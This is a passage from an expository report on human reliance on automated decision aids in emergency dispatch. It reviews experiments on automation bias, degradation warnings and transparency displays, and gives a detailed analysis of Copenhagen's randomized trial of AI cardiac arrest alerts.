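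Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment partly contradicts this. They had 56 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, which could develop nine kinds of fault. One aid diagnosed the fault, a second also listed the steps to fix it, and a third carried out the steps once the student agreed. A control group had no aid. Students could check a diagnosis by opening two to four readings, each visible for only ten seconds, so checking took some effort.

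All three aids improved performance and reduced workload. Only students who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work, but automation bias appeared with all three aids, however much they automated. Having operators carry out the steps themselves may therefore preserve their ability to take over without protecting against a wrong diagnosis. In dispatch, a false cardiac arrest alert could still mislead a call-taker who picks the code by hand.

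The share of people who follow bad advice varies widely, even on nearly the same task. In two earlier studies with the capsule simulator, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not opened all the readings they needed. People who had never seen the aid fail during training were more prone to skip checks, which is a reason to let trainees see a few bad proposals before they face one on a live call.

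Checking does not always help. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues traced errors to three causes. Some participants looked at too little information, some discounted readings that contradicted the aid, and some opened the right readings but did not take them in. Requiring dispatchers to tick a box to confirm a check could at best reduce errors of the first kind.

*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports an air traffic control experiment in which people judged whether aircraft would come into conflict. They made more errors with a wrong aid than with none, and when they answered correctly despite the wrong advice, they were slower than without an aid. The aids were 75% or 95% reliable. The study used a mathematical model in which a person gathers evidence for each answer until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. With the 75% aid, people mostly treated the advice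 as information about evidence they were gathering themselves. With the 95% aid, they treated the advice itself as direct evidence for an answer, so a very reliable aid has more influence on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

The opposite error, rejecting good advice, is also common. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports two experiments in which the person and the aid together mostly performed worse than the aid would have alone. Letting dispatchers overrule a program can therefore introduce errors as well as correct them. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the program is wrong and whether the dispatcher has information that the program lacks.

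### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Results from experiments with a few dozen people differ partly by chance. A meta-analysis published in 2014 pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the aids from least to most automated and calculated how consistently a result rose or fell as automation increased. A score of 1 means the result always rose, and −1 means it always fell.

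As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved, with an average score of 0.51. Performance after a complete breakdown fell (−0.34), as did situation awareness (−0.29), and workload tended to fall (−0.24). The researchers called this trade-off between routine performance and performance after failure the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. The harm seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In a control room, a program would cross that boundary if it went from flagging a possible cardiac arrest to proposing an ambulance.

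These scores measure how consistent a trend is, not how large it is. A score of −0.34 could go with a delay of one second or one minute. The result for breakdowns comes from only nine experiments and a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The researchers had a good reason to predict that direction, but a two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. "Breakdown" here means the aid stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand, so the figure applies better to an outage than to bad advice.

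In at least one experiment, however, people with the most automated aid coped better with a total failure than people whose aid only gave recommendations. The most automated aid in this 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it. Its users apparently did better because they had spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses. But they also had a fixed interval in which to use the veto, so the two groups worked under different time pressure.

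Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) objected more broadly that the trade-off does not appear in complex, realistic work, citing studies in which licensed operators ran full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms. Experienced operators have procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge about the plant, any of which might reduce the effect of a failure. If so, a theory built mainly on simplified tasks could badly overstate the danger in a professional control room.

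Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in the same year that these studies did not properly test the lumberjack effect. The effect is a trade-off in which people come to depend on automation because it helps them, and then perform worse when it fails. If a higher degree of automation made little difference to routine work, its users may never have come to depend on it, and it would not be surprising if its failure did little harm.

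The reply weakens the nuclear studies as evidence against the effect, but provides no evidence for it in professional control rooms. For dispatch, the exchange suggests looking at how much staff rely on an aid, which its level of automation may not reveal. Losing vehicle proposals that dispatchers have accepted on nearly every call for three years would affect their work more than losing proposals they routinely ignore.

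### The 70% threshold

Diagnostic aids tell the user whether something is wrong. Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable these aids must be to improve performance. They fitted a line relating reliability to benefit, using 35 data points from 20 studies. The line crossed zero at about 70% reliability, below which people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

The 70% figure is convenient but easy to misuse. It is an average over different tasks, so the true threshold for any one of them may be well above or below 70%. It also counts all errors alike, although missed cardiac arrests and false alarms do different kinds of harm. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high, apparently because busy people relied on a poor aid to save effort. An aid that does no harm in a quiet week might therefore harm a dispatch centre's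 performance on New Year's Eve.

How well people do the job unaided also matters. Suppose call-takers get 97% of addresses right when they type them themselves. An address aid with 85% accuracy is well above the threshold, but it would make the records less accurate unless someone corrected its errors.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how quickly errors can build up. A program correctly transcribes 98% of callers' addresses into the CAD record. A faulty update then cuts its accuracy to 85%. The screen looks the same, and 200 calls come in before anyone reacts.

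The number of wrong addresses that reach dispatch is the number of calls, times the program's error rate, times the share of addresses that nobody checks. This assumes that operators choose at random which addresses to check and catch every error in the ones they check.

| Accuracy of the program | Wrong addresses in 200 calls | Reach dispatch if operators check 90% | Reach dispatch if operators check 30% |
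|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 85% | 30 | 3 | 21 |

While the program is working well, a careful operator who checks 90% of the addresses makes 120 more checks than a casual one who checks 30%, and prevents only between two and three more errors. Few people would keep up about 50 checks for each error found through a busy shift. After the update, the same 120 checks prevent 18 errors, but the operator's habits were formed when checking hardly seemed worthwhile.

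Real checks miss some errors. If each one finds only 80% of the errors it covers, about eight wrong addresses reach dispatch at the higher checking rate and 23 at the lower one. Compared with perfect checks, this adds more wrong addresses for the careful operator, because that operator relies on checks to catch more of them.

A call-taker who checks 30% of the addresses will find on average about one error in the first 20 calls after the update, which they could easily mistake for bad luck. If ten call-takers share the 200 calls equally, each takes only 20, so none of them sees much evidence that the program has deteriorated, even though the centre as a whole has plenty.

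### Recent experiments

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take to notice that an automated aid has become less reliable. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially either 75% or 90% reliable. After training, the aid's reliability silently dropped by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked its individual answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they believed it had become worse.

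The researchers' fitted curves show that participants were slow to report a decline in the aid's performance. With an aid that started at 90% and lost 10 points, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of reporting the decline within 20 items, about a 50% chance within 40, and a 94% chance within 100. False reports were also common. By the end of 100 items, a typical participant had about a 9% chance of reporting a decline in an unchanged 90% aid and a 31% chance with an unchanged 75% aid.

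People were slower to suspect a small loss in the better aid. After 100 items, an aid that started at 90% had to lose about 4.6 percentage points before half of participants would report a decline, compared with 2.5 points for an aid that started at 75%. The difference was not clear in the first 40 items. This broadly supports the older idea that good early performance makes people explain away later errors, although Parasuraman and colleagues found an effect only from whether reliability was constant, not from how high it was. The two results can both hold because the tasks differed, as Tan and colleagues asked people to watch for a decline and gave them little else to do.

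The fictional address program lost 13 points, which should be easier to notice than a loss of 10. But its users were talking to callers, and nobody had told them to expect a decline. The participants in the scratch-inspection task probably did nearly as well as people can by attention alone, which is why designers have tried displays that show when an aid has become less reliable.

In a 2025 experiment on automated driving, Ye, Liu and Butz found that people who trusted the vehicle more had lower situation awareness. This agrees with older work on complacency, but the correlation does not show whether trust made people stop looking or whether people who had stopped looking saw fewer reasons to distrust the vehicle.

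Schrills and Franke (2026) argue in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* that current AI extends the old problems of automation instead of replacing them. They expect miscalibrated trust, lost awareness and fading skill to become worse because AI systems learn from data and are harder to see into. Their argument is theoretical and includes no experiment. The results from scratch inspection and driving are compatible with it, but neither experiment had people take urgent calls with a conversational AI that gave them wrong advice. The experiments also do not show whether a fluent explanation makes such advice harder to reject than a bare code on a screen.

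### How far students resemble dispatchers

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices. They found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The conclusion about training seems too strong given the capsule experiments, in which people who had seen the aid fail in training checked more. Training may reduce the problem without removing it.

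Air traffic controllers are probably the professional group tested that is most like dispatchers, since both follow many moving vehicles on a screen and talk to crews by radio. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found that professional controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, and that their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. The pilots who followed the wrong advice about ice also had flying experience.

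Some differences between students in a simulator and working dispatchers make dispatchers more likely to catch a bad proposal, and others make them less likely. The engineering students had just learned an invented system, were working for €70 and could not ask a colleague. Dispatchers know that a mistake could kill someone. They also know their city, can often hear the person at the next desk and may remember that a bridge is closed. These sources of information give them more chances to catch a bad proposal, unless the centre has taken them away, as London did.

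Laboratory aids fail far more often than most dispatch centres would tolerate. Even the better program in the gauge experiment missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, and participants knew it was fallible. A dispatcher might work for months with an aid that makes no noticeable mistake. If people learn to stop checking an aid that performs steadily, laboratory experiments may well understate the effect.

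Failures are also simpler in the laboratory. An experimenter switches the aid off or inserts a wrong diagnosis, while in London the software worked as designed but had false information about the ambulances. Human factors researchers still disagree about how to classify such cases. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a commentary in that debate, accepts that classifying failures may not directly help prevent them but argues that it could help testers identify hazards before a system goes into use.

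Vu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether findings from cockpits and power plants apply to office work with information systems. Dispatch lies in between, as desk work under severe time pressure. It is probably also true in dispatch that operators with other tasks will miss silent failures and that wrong advice can leave them worse off than no advice. But the percentages don't carry over. Between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis on nearly the same simulator, so neither figure can be used to predict how many call-takers would follow a false alert. Estimating that requires trials with working dispatchers, such as Copenhagen's trial of cardiac arrest alerts.

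## Experiments on telling operators that automation is degraded

The people in Tan and colleagues' scratch-inspection experiment were slow to notice that their aid had become less reliable, even though their job was to look for a decline. A control room can instead display a cue when an aid is degraded, so that operators do not have to infer the decline from repeated errors. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but that principle does not specify what the cue should contain. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, driving and process control, so applying it to dispatch requires extrapolating from those fields.

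### Four kinds of cue

A cue is useful only if the operator can do something different after seeing it.

| Cue | Example in dispatch | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Running confidence level | Confidence in the live transcript drops from 95% to 70% during a call | Read the address back to the caller and rely less on the transcript |
| Notice of a lost function | Live translation has stopped | Bring in an interpreter at once |
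| Warning of stale or missing data | No ambulance positions have arrived since 14:03 | Ask crews where they are, and keep using functions that do not need positions |
| Explanation of a weakness | The transcript often confuses "fifteen" and "fifty" on bad lines | Check house numbers and spend less effort on the rest |

These cues depend on different kinds of knowledge. A computer can detect a lost function or old data with a simple check of whether a program is still replying or how old a time stamp is. A confidence level is usually the aid's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, which can be far too high when the data are incomplete, as with the closed bridge. A weakness can be explained to operators only after someone has discovered it.

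Schrills and Franke point out that stale or incomplete input degrades every output that depends on it. A warning about old vehicle positions should therefore appear beside the ambulance proposal and the estimated arrival time as well as on the map. In their example of missing information that no time stamp would reveal, a program predicts an emergency patient's needs from health data, while the staff know that the patient does not speak the language and will need extra help.

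### Confidence displays for pilots and drivers

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 received continual updates on its confidence in its ability to do the job.

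The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

An aid's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether any single piece of its advice is right. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time in ordinary conditions, which make up three-quarters of flights, and 50% of the time in the remaining quarter, so that it is right 80% of the time overall. A pilot who knows only the 80% figure has the same reason to follow the advice on every flight, including those where it is right only half the time.

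The reversals may matter as much for dispatch as the stalls. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that experts often struggle to recognise bad AI predictions and recover from them. A dispatcher who has sent the wrong ambulance can still send another, and a drop in confidence after the first decision is a reason to review it.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a similar display with 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw a row of up to seven bars showing how well the car could currently drive itself, while a control group drove without them. On average, drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also reported less trust in the car.

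### When lower trust is an improvement

Trust is an attitude, distinct from reliance and performance. Reliance is what people do with the aid, such as following its advice, checking it or leaving it to work alone. Performance is the result, such as a safe landing or an ambulance that arrives in time. The lower trust in Helldin and colleagues' experiment is therefore not necessarily a point against the display.

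Trust, reliance and takeover speed can move in different directions. The drivers with the bars trusted the car less, but in one respect they relied on it more, because they looked away from the road for longer. They also took over faster. Apparently they could look away because the bars helped them tell when they needed to take over. A questionnaire about trust alone would not have measured the differences in reliance or takeover speed.

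Lower trust does not by itself show better trust calibration, because drivers might have become too suspicious of a car that was performing well. McGuirl and Sarter's evidence is more direct because they compared the pilots' estimates with the aid's actual accuracy. If a transcription program's accuracy falls from 98% to 85%, call-takers should trust it less, and a manager would be wrong to treat that drop in trust as a fault in the warning.

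Trust also has to recover after a repair. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to recalibrate when an aid's performance fluctuates or its output conflicts with other sources. If a centre announces a fault but not its repair, staff may keep doing by hand what the software can do again.

### Risk updates for drone pilots

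A 2024 NASA experiment tested the same drone pilots with and without an automated assistant and found no significant difference in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*). This result seems at first to count against such displays.

In one experiment, ten pilots each supervised four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire. In half of the trials, an assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a response once the score reached 50. The experimenters had scripted the scores and recommendations in advance. The assistant reported trouble with the mission, such as a battery draining too fast, but never reported that its own advice had become less reliable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether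 people use a faulty aid better when they know about the fault.

The assistant was also more effective than the summary suggests. When one drone's battery began to drain quickly, all ten pilots acted when they had the assistant, but only two did without it. Most of the others had not noticed the problem. When bad weather affected all four drones, ten pilots acted with the assistant and five without it.

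Eight pilots acted on the battery problem only when they had the assistant's help, and none acted only without it. If the assistant had made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The difference in the weather trials is less certain, because the corresponding chance is about one in 16.

Average response times leave out much of this difference because they exclude pilots who never responded. In the weather trials, the ten assisted pilots took an average of 34 seconds to act, compared with 67 seconds for the five unassisted pilots who acted. In the battery trials, only two unassisted pilots had a response time.

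The questionnaires showed almost none of this. Average trust was 4.55 out of 5 with the assistant and 4.33 without, and the main score for situation awareness was almost identical. Dulchinos and colleagues suspect that their awareness questionnaire was not sensitive enough. Pilots rated their own awareness, and a pilot who has missed a failing battery may still feel well informed.

### Showing how the automation works

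Degradation cues are one form of what researchers call transparency, which means showing what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. More than half had military settings, the rest came from driving, civil defence, aviation, nuclear power and robotics, and none came from emergency dispatch.

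The review's most encouraging results come from tasks in which a person accepts or rejects a proposal, as a dispatcher does with a proposed ambulance. In three of these experiments, people made better decisions when they could see more of the reasoning behind the proposals, and no experiment found worse decisions. The effect on speed was less consistent. People judged proposals faster in two experiments and more slowly in one, and a fourth found no difference.

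More transparency did not always lead to more checking. In one experiment, airline pilots reviewing a program's suggestions for diverting aircraft verified them less often when the program showed more of its reasoning. Checking less saves time if the program is right, but if it is wrong, a clear display of its bad reasoning may discourage the check that would have exposed the error.

Where designers put the information may matter too. The review describes three experiments with licensed nuclear operators, which Skraaning and Jamieson published as *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). In two of them, the control room displayed the automation's activity next to the pumps, valves and other components concerned, and operators responded faster and reported less workload. Operators' situation awareness improved when spoken messages gave the cause of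 an equipment failure, but not when the messages only identified what had failed.

In the remaining experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant and reported its activity on separate screens. These screens had no measurable benefit, and operators detected fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the agent and the plant, and that the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. The type of automation had also changed, so the separate screens may not fully explain the result. Still, the result is a good argument against giving dispatchers a separate "AI status" screen.

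The evidence is limited because twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and some had as few as ten participants. The review also excluded trust, so its results cover awareness, workload and performance but not whether transparency calibrates trust.

### Explaining where an aid is weak

A confidence level can show operators that an aid is performing poorly without showing them what to check. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) studied instructions that explained one weakness of an AI aid. They ran two experiments in which people worked with the aid on a task that kept changing and was more demanding in the second experiment. The explanation improved the joint performance of the person and the AI.

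Such instructions are more like training than an alarm. They do not distract from a call in progress, but the call-taker has to remember them at the right moment. They also cover only known weaknesses. If a call-taker has learned that the transcript gets house numbers wrong, the instructions would not warn them when an update introduces errors in street names.

People can discover some of an automated aid's weaknesses themselves if they see the situation before the advice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked online participants to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. The experiment had two phases with 90 people each. The AI was always right in one phase. In the other, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a condition that participants did not know about. Some participants first saw information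 about satellites, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry, while others went straight to the proposed flight path. Everyone made an initial decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Participants who saw the background information first made better judgements, were better at working out when the AI failed, and had better-calibrated trust. This suggests showing dispatchers the age of the vehicle positions above the proposed ambulance rather than in small print below it. But the participants had no time limit, and a dispatcher with several calls waiting can hardly form a separate opinion before looking at each proposal.

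Time pressure also makes explanations less useful when operators have to ask for them. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts found an AI agent's explanations helpful but seldom asked for them, mainly because they felt short of time. They usually asked when the agent disagreed with them, so they were unlikely to see an explanation when they and the agent agreed on a wrong decision. NASA's drone pilots could type "why" to get the reasons for a recommendation, but several said they would rather have had the reasons without asking.

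Checking an explanation also has to be easier than solving the original problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. A highlighted route did reduce it, because people could see where the line crossed a wall. The benefit was greatest in the hardest mazes. In dispatch, "Position 12 minutes old" is closer to the highlighted route, while a paragraph on how the software weighs distance, road speed and crew skills is closer to the written directions.

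### Reading a cue and taking over the work

Reading a cue adds a little work, but the fault behind it may add much more because someone has to do what the automation was doing. A single workload score taken at the end of a shift doesn't separate the two.

How much effort a display takes to read depends on its design. Vu and colleagues note that communicating uncertainty directly affects workload and where people look. In one driving simulator study, a visual uncertainty display led to safer takeovers but significantly increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks. Only two experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found that transparency increased workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other they had more text to read. Van de Merwe's later dissertation on collision avoidance at sea, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance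 in Supervisory Control*, found that transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload.

How hard it is to take over from automation depends partly on whether the operator understands what has happened. According to *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, workload rises suddenly when something unexpected occurs and the operator cannot make sense of the automation's behaviour. A good cue can reduce the time the operator spends working out the fault, but the operator still has to do the manual work.

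A dispatch centre could measure the work of reading a new display separately from the work of taking over when the software fails. If it first ran the display for a few weeks while the software worked normally, any increase in workload would come mostly from reading it. A drill in which the software lost a function would then add the work of taking over. Without the first measurement, managers might blame the display for work that the fault had caused, or remove a useful warning because staff disliked the shifts on which it appeared.

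### False and frequent warnings

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false warnings if real faults are rare. Suppose a program checks the quality of live transcription once an hour, and quality is poor in one hour out of 200. It detects 95% of the bad hours and gives a false warning in 2% of the good ones. Over 2,000 hours, it will give about ten correct warnings and 40 false ones.

A call-taker who finds that four out of five warnings are false has good reason to pay less attention to them. Even true warnings can fail to help when there are too many, as with London's backlog of exception messages in 1992.

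One remedy is to warn people only when they seem to be relying on the aid too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested cues that appeared when a person's behaviour suggested poor trust calibration, and found that the cues improved calibration. In dispatch, such a cue might appear when a call-taker keeps accepting addresses without checking them after the program's accuracy has fallen. The software would need to detect both the lack of checking and the fall in accuracy, and the fall in accuracy is hard to detect.

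Warnings about old data have fewer false alarms, since a computer only has to subtract one time from another, but the time limit is difficult to choose. Ambulances regularly lose contact in tunnels and underground car parks, so a limit of 20 seconds would produce constant warnings. But a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h moves one kilometre in 90 seconds, which may be enough to change which ambulance is closest. A centre might mark a single vehicle's position as old after 90 seconds and warn the whole room only when many vehicles stop reporting at the same time.

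When warnings are rarer, the absence of a warning is harder to interpret. Vu and colleagues observe that people who expect a system to report critical situations can stop monitoring it and concentrate on other tasks. Helldin and colleagues' drivers seem to have benefited in this way, but relying on warnings becomes dangerous if the warning system itself fails. The absence of a warning may mean that all is well or that nothing is checking for problems. The same ambiguity affected Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model.

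A permanent "OK" light helps operators detect degraded automation only if it depends on a real test. In Parasuraman and colleagues' gauge experiment, the green light stayed on while the program missed malfunctions. The time of the last successful check is more informative, because an operator can see that it has stopped advancing.

### Vehicle positions that are 12 minutes old

An invented example shows how much the wording of a notice can matter. The link that carries ambulance positions fails at 14:03, and the map keeps showing every vehicle where it was then. At 14:15 someone reports that a man has collapsed. The CAD system proposes Ambulance 7, which appears to be 1.5 km from him.

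Ambulance 7 has been driving directly away from the scene at 40 km/h for those 12 minutes. It is now 8 km beyond its marker and 9.5 km from the patient. At the same speed it will need about 14 minutes to reach him instead of just over two. The map shows Ambulance 12 on the other side of town, but it is free and 2 km away.

With no cue, the dispatcher has little reason to reject Ambulance 7. The markers have stopped moving, but someone handling several incidents may not notice. The dispatcher will probably discover the mistake only if the crew mention their location when they accept the call.

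If a banner reads "System performance reduced", the dispatcher knows that something is wrong, but not whether it affects addresses, priorities, vehicles or the speed of the screen. Ignoring the banner leaves the error in place. Checking everything takes time away from other calls and may lead the dispatcher to distrust functions that still work, not just the faulty one.

A more useful notice would read: "No vehicle positions since 14:03 (12 minutes old). Closest-ambulance proposals may be wrong. Addresses and priorities still work. Dispatchers: confirm locations by radio before sending." It states which data are missing, how old the last positions are, which proposals may be wrong and who must check. The dispatcher can keep using the rest of the system and ask nearby crews where they are, which should reveal Ambulance 12.

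The age of a vehicle's position has to be measured from when the vehicle recorded it. If it is measured from the last screen refresh, old positions on the map may appear to be a few seconds old.

Knowing the age of the data also helps when two sources disagree. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 pilots described conflicts between sources of information in the cockpit, most often about the weather. They usually trusted the aircraft's certified built-in system over an app, and their reasons included accuracy, reliability and recency. They also acted on the certified system because their training and the rules required it. A dispatcher whose centre expects staff to follow the CAD proposal might do the same even when the notice is on the screen. The instruction to confirm by radio therefore has to give the dispatcher authority to choose a different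 ambulance.

Dispatchers also need enough time to act on the notice. Reading it takes a few seconds, but if a dispatcher sends 20 ambulances an hour and spends an extra 45 seconds on the radio checking the position of each, the checks take 15 minutes of every hour. That may be manageable on a quiet afternoon. During busy periods, a supervisor could have one person collect positions from all the crews and update a shared list, though entries for moving vehicles would be out of date within a minute or two.

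None of the experiments described here compared no cue, a generic warning and a specific notice in a working control room. The case for a specific notice rests on findings that people judge proposals better when they can see the basis for them, and that explanations help when they are easy to check. A trial could test such a notice by freezing vehicle positions in a dispatch simulator and counting how often dispatchers choose the ambulance that is actually closest.

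### When call-taker and dispatcher see different things

The notice creates a new risk if it appears only on the dispatcher's screen. The call-taker sees an estimated arrival time of two minutes and passes it on to the caller. This is a mode error, because the call-taker is acting as if the software were still tracking ambulances. A neighbour who was about to fetch a defibrillator might decide to wait for the crew instead.

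A call-taker might see a warning that live translation has become unreliable and enter an address that still needs checking. The address looks like any other on the dispatcher's screen, so the dispatcher assumes that the call-taker has confirmed it. The call-taker, meanwhile, expects the dispatcher to query anything that looks odd on the map. As a result, neither checks the address, though both have the authority to do so.

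Srivastava and colleagues' results offer some support for giving people a shared understanding of the situation before they act, but their experiment paired one person with one program. Two people at separate desks also need to know what the other can see. In a small room they can ask each other. Elsewhere, the software could attach the warning to the incident record, so that "translated address, not confirmed" stays beside the address until someone confirms it and enters their name.

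Restoring a function requires the same care. If vehicle positions return at 14:40 but the notice disappears from only one screen, the dispatcher may stop checking locations while the call-taker still tells callers that a person is confirming them. Clearing the notice from every screen at once would prevent this, provided that new positions have arrived from the vehicles, not just that the link is working again.

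## Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts and dispatchers' use of automated advice

From September 2018 to December 2019, an AI program analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest, and a randomized trial tested whether its alerts helped call-takers. The program gave them no sign of whether it was running. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found that call-takers recognised about as many arrests without the alerts as with them, although the program alone detected more arrests than they did.

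The software is long out of date, but the trial still matters because it tested working call-takers on live calls, which the laboratory experiments could not do.

### How the alerts worked

When a person's heart stops, the caller usually has to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and the call-taker has to recognise the arrest before coaching the caller through it. In Copenhagen, the call-takers are nurses and paramedics who have completed six weeks of training. They are called medical dispatchers, but *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework* explains that separate technical dispatchers send the vehicles.

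Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of Copenhagen's emergency calls. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, call-takers correctly identify about 75% of these arrests. In *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a review of 32 studies, Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021) found that the main difficulty is callers reporting gasping as breathing. In one of those studies, callers also gave conflicting information about consciousness in 54% of the arrests that call-takers missed.

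The Copenhagen program transcribed each call and passed the text to a classifier, which recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything the caller and call-taker had said so far. If a woman reported that her husband had collapsed, then that he wouldn't wake up, and then that he was "sort of snoring", each phrase might raise the probability. The program generated an alert once the probability passed a fixed threshold.

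The alert was a conspicuous message on the call-taker's main screen. It read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to the trial's registry entry, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls* (Emergency Medical Services, Capital Region, Denmark). Call-takers could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The message came with no reasons, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a call-taker could not tell whether it was based on the snoring or on a word the program had misrecognized.

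### What the trial compared

The program flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 entered the trial. A random number generator assigned 2,581 calls to the group with visible alerts. In the other 2,661, the computer hid the alert but recorded its time. Because the trial randomized calls rather than people, the same nurse might see an alert on one call and none on the next.

Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 calls, mostly because the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry showed no arrest. They also left out repeat calls, calls from the police, calls forwarded from other health lines, arrests witnessed by an ambulance crew, and calls in which someone had already started CPR. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

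| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the call-taker recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15). By a standard calculation from these counts, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven, so the result does not prove that the alerts were useless.

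The trial had little chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. Blomberg and colleagues chose the number of calls to detect a ten-percentage-point improvement because an earlier study had found a gap of that size between the program and the call-takers. But call-takers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so a gain of that size would have required a recognition rate above 100%.

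Call-takers did so well because the analysis included only arrests that the program had flagged, which were apparently easier to recognise. Across all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls that the program processed, call-takers recognised 77.5%, or about 860. They recognised 600 of the 654 in the analysis, so they recognised only about 260 (57%) of the other 456. Those 456 include arrests that the program missed and arrests that the researchers excluded for other reasons. The trial therefore tested the alerts mainly on arrests that call-takers were more likely to recognise without help.

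In each group, call-takers recognised at least 90 more arrests than they gave CPR instructions for. Some callers who received no instructions could not reach the patient, and others were health professionals who may not have needed coaching. Better detection could not have helped with these calls, because the call-taker had already recognised the arrest.

### Why most alerts were false

The program was right about 97% of all calls, far above the 70% threshold from laboratory studies of diagnostic aids. But more than four out of five of its alerts were wrong, because cardiac arrest is rare.

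The program flagged 85.0% of cardiac arrests (its sensitivity) and did not flag 97.4% of other calls (its specificity). Applying these rates to the 169,049 calls it processed gives the approximate numbers below.

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| All calls | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

Of the 5,310 alerts, 944 were correct, a positive predictive value of 17.8%. The call-takers' judgement was less sensitive than the alerts but much more specific (99.6%), and when they concluded that a patient was in cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

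Ignoring an alert can therefore be reasonable. If the caller has just said that the patient is sitting up and asking for water, the call-taker has better evidence than a message that is usually wrong. Call-takers would also have learned from experience that the alerts seldom added new information. Of the 2,581 alerts shown, only 22 (one in 117) concerned a confirmed arrest, included in the analysis, that the call-taker never recognised.

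An alert still raised the probability of an arrest from about 0.7% to 17.8%, high enough to justify asking again whether the patient was breathing normally. The protocol gave call-takers only two options, to ignore the alert or send the full response. A third option, such as listening to the patient's breathing for ten seconds, would have suited a warning that was right about one time in six.

### What heeding every alert would have changed

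If call-takers had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognised those 22 additional arrests, and the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner on average. According to the registry entry, survival falls by 10% for each minute before CPR begins, so 20 seconds could matter for some patients, though the trial did not measure survival.

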